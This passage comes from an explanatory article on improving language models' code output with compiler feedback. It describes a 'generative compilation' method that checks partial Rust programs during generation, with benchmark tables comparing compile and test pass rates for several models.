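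The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the error messages from the effect of extra attempts, because the baseline had only one attempt and retrying without error messages can also fix many compile failures.

Compiler feedback also reduces some types of error more than others. On the tasks where it helped most, it reduced undefined references, such as calls to functions that don't exist, by 87% and syntax errors by 75%, but programs in the wrong language by only 44%. Kjellberg and colleagues suggest that models do best when a message points to a specific repair. For a Python program, gcc reports a syntax error without indicating that the language is wrong.

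Getting programs to compile fixed only some of the incorrect ones. Kjellberg and colleagues checked by hand the programs that all 16 models wrote for three tasks, 48 with compiler feedback and 48 without. Feedback reduced the number of incorrect programs, including those that didn't compile, from 26 to 14, but the number of fully correct programs rose only from 12 to 16. The rest of the improvement was in partly correct programs. For the full set of tasks, the study scores programs by their similarity to reference solutions, which is a poor measure of whether they work.

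### Checking a program while the model writes it

When the compiler checks only the finished file, a mistake near the top can break all the code that depends on it, and the compiler then reports dozens of errors at once. To catch mistakes earlier, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues developed generative compilation, which turns an unfinished Rust program into a complete one that the ordinary compiler can check.

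Suppose that a model has written this much of a function:

```rust
fn format_message(message: &mut String) -> String {
    let tag = &message[..4];
    message.clear();
    let urgent = tag.
```

This is a version of the earlier Rust example: `tag` refers to part of the message, so Rust forbids using it after the third line erases the message. The software completes the program like this:

```rust
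fn format_message(message: &mut String) -> String {
    let tag = &message[..4];
    message.clear();
    &tag;
    hole()
}
```

The software keeps the finished lines unchanged. From the unfinished line, it keeps only the use of `tag`, since the model hasn't generated what comes after the dot. The function must return text, so the software adds `hole()`, a placeholder that the compiler accepts as a value of any type, and then closes the brace.

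The compiler rejects this program because it uses `tag` after the change to the message. The software matches the error to its place in the original text and sends the model its unfinished code with the error message. The model then starts the file again and can, for example, make `tag` a separate copy. A filter would only have blocked the dot, without giving a reason or letting the model change the second line.

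Other unfinished code needs different treatment:

- **Function calls:** The software asks the compiler how many arguments the function takes and fills in the missing ones with placeholders.
- **Loops:** An unfinished loop might give away a variable that a later line would refill before the next round. The software ends the loop with a placeholder that halts the program, so the compiler doesn't check a second round.
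- **Errors that later code could fix:** As with the undeclared functions mentioned earlier, the software ignores these until the file is finished.

The checker runs while the model writes. When it finishes a check, it moves on to the newest version of the text and skips any in between. This works with any commercial model that streams its output.

### Why early checking guarantees less than a filter

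Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues designed the checker to be complete. They proved completeness for Featherweight Rust, a small language that captures Rust's main rules about references, and verified the proof in Lean. For full Rust, they give informal arguments for each feature.

In Featherweight Rust, the checker is exact immediately after a complete statement, but in the middle of one it can accept code that no continuation can make valid. In real Rust, if the model starts writing the name of a function that doesn't exist, the checker won't reject it until the name is complete.

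Detecting an error late does less harm here than in a filter, because the model can start again. But the model may run out of restarts before it finds a repair. The final compilation can prevent the system from returning an invalid program, but the user may then get no program at all.

The method is much easier to build than a filter for Rust, which nobody has built yet. It uses about 5,000 lines of code to complete unfinished programs and about 3,000 to communicate with the model, and it relies on the existing compiler for everything else.

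### What early feedback adds

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models on two kinds of difficult Rust task. In the first, models translated 20 C libraries into Rust. The team had started with 100 libraries and removed those that strong models could already translate without feedback. In the second, models wrote 30 small programs using libraries that had changed in the previous six months. Each model attempted every task twice.

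Without feedback, an average of 65.9% of the outputs didn't compile. Feedback on finished programs reduced this to 20.7%, and adding feedback during generation reduced it to 13.1%. For the three commercial models, these are the shares of outputs that didn't compile:

| Model and task | No feedback | Feedback afterwards | Feedback during and afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, translation | 51.8% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
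| GPT-5.3 Codex, translation | 46.1% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, translation | 61.4% | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, changed libraries | 51.7% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, changed libraries | 65.0% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, changed libraries | 68.3% | 16.7% | 13.3% |

These are the shares that passed the tests:

| Model and task | No feedback | Feedback afterwards | Feedback during and afterwards |
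|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, translation | 32.0% | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, translation | 35.5% | 61.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, translation | 23.7% | 50.4% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, changed libraries | 43.3% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, changed libraries | 35.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, changed libraries | 26.7% | 78.3% | 80.0% |

Ordinary compiler feedback accounts for most of the improvement. Across all seven models and both tasks, an average of 26% of programs passed the tests without feedback, 60% with feedback afterwards and 63% with both kinds.

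The zero failures for Opus 4.8 come from 60 programs, four of which had failed when feedback came afterwards. Even if the runs were independent, zero failures in 60 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%.

The gains varied between models. For the open model Kimi K2.7, early feedback reduced compile failures in translation from 38.6% to 11.0% and raised the share of translations that passed the tests from 39.9% to 53.9%. The compile rate of the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, barely improved. It needed more than ten restarts on 41% of tasks, and Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues observed that weaker models often wrote the same faulty code again.

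In a replay of 961 faulty files at a typical generation speed, the checker reported an error within 3 lines of its location half the time, compared with 89 lines for a compiler that waits for the end of the file. Early reports also contained an average of 5.5 error messages instead of 13.8.

Stopping early also saves time. Feedback after generation added an average of 233 seconds per task compared with no feedback, while the combined method added 135 seconds. Most of the saving came from models that needed many attempts. For Opus 4.8, however, the combined method took about two seconds longer than feedback after generation.

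For the first few restarts, feedback on the finished file fixed more programs per restart than early feedback, because the model received all the errors at once. Early feedback did better from the fourth restart on. A system that allows only two or three attempts may therefore do better with feedback on the finished file, although each attempt takes longer.

### How the combinations compare

| Combination | Guarantee | Delay | Training | Access to the model |
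|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema training with the provider's filter | Matches a supported schema, unless the model refuses or runs out of tokens | Little after the first use of a schema | Done by the provider | Ordinary commercial access |
| Model trained to fit a filter | Same as the filter's | The filter's own, with fewer timeouts | Reinforcement learning for each filter | Weights and token probabilities |
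| GrammarRL | Same as the grammar filter's | One filtered generation | Reinforcement learning for each grammar | Weights and token probabilities |
| Compiler feedback afterwards | Any program the compiler accepts is valid, but there may be none | One more generation or edit per failure | None | Ordinary commercial access |
| Compiler feedback during generation | Same as feedback afterwards | Partial generations, often less in total | None | Commercial access that sends text as the model writes it |

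The guarantees in the table cover different rules. A provider's schema filter checks the format of the data, and a grammar filter checks syntax. The compiler checks every rule of the language, including those that no existing filter checks.

The combinations also differ in how much work a compiler upgrade requires. A developer who has trained a model to fit a filter may have to update the filter and then retrain the model. Feedback on finished programs comes from the new compiler immediately. With feedback during generation, the developer must also update the rules for completing unfinished code if the upgrade adds syntax.
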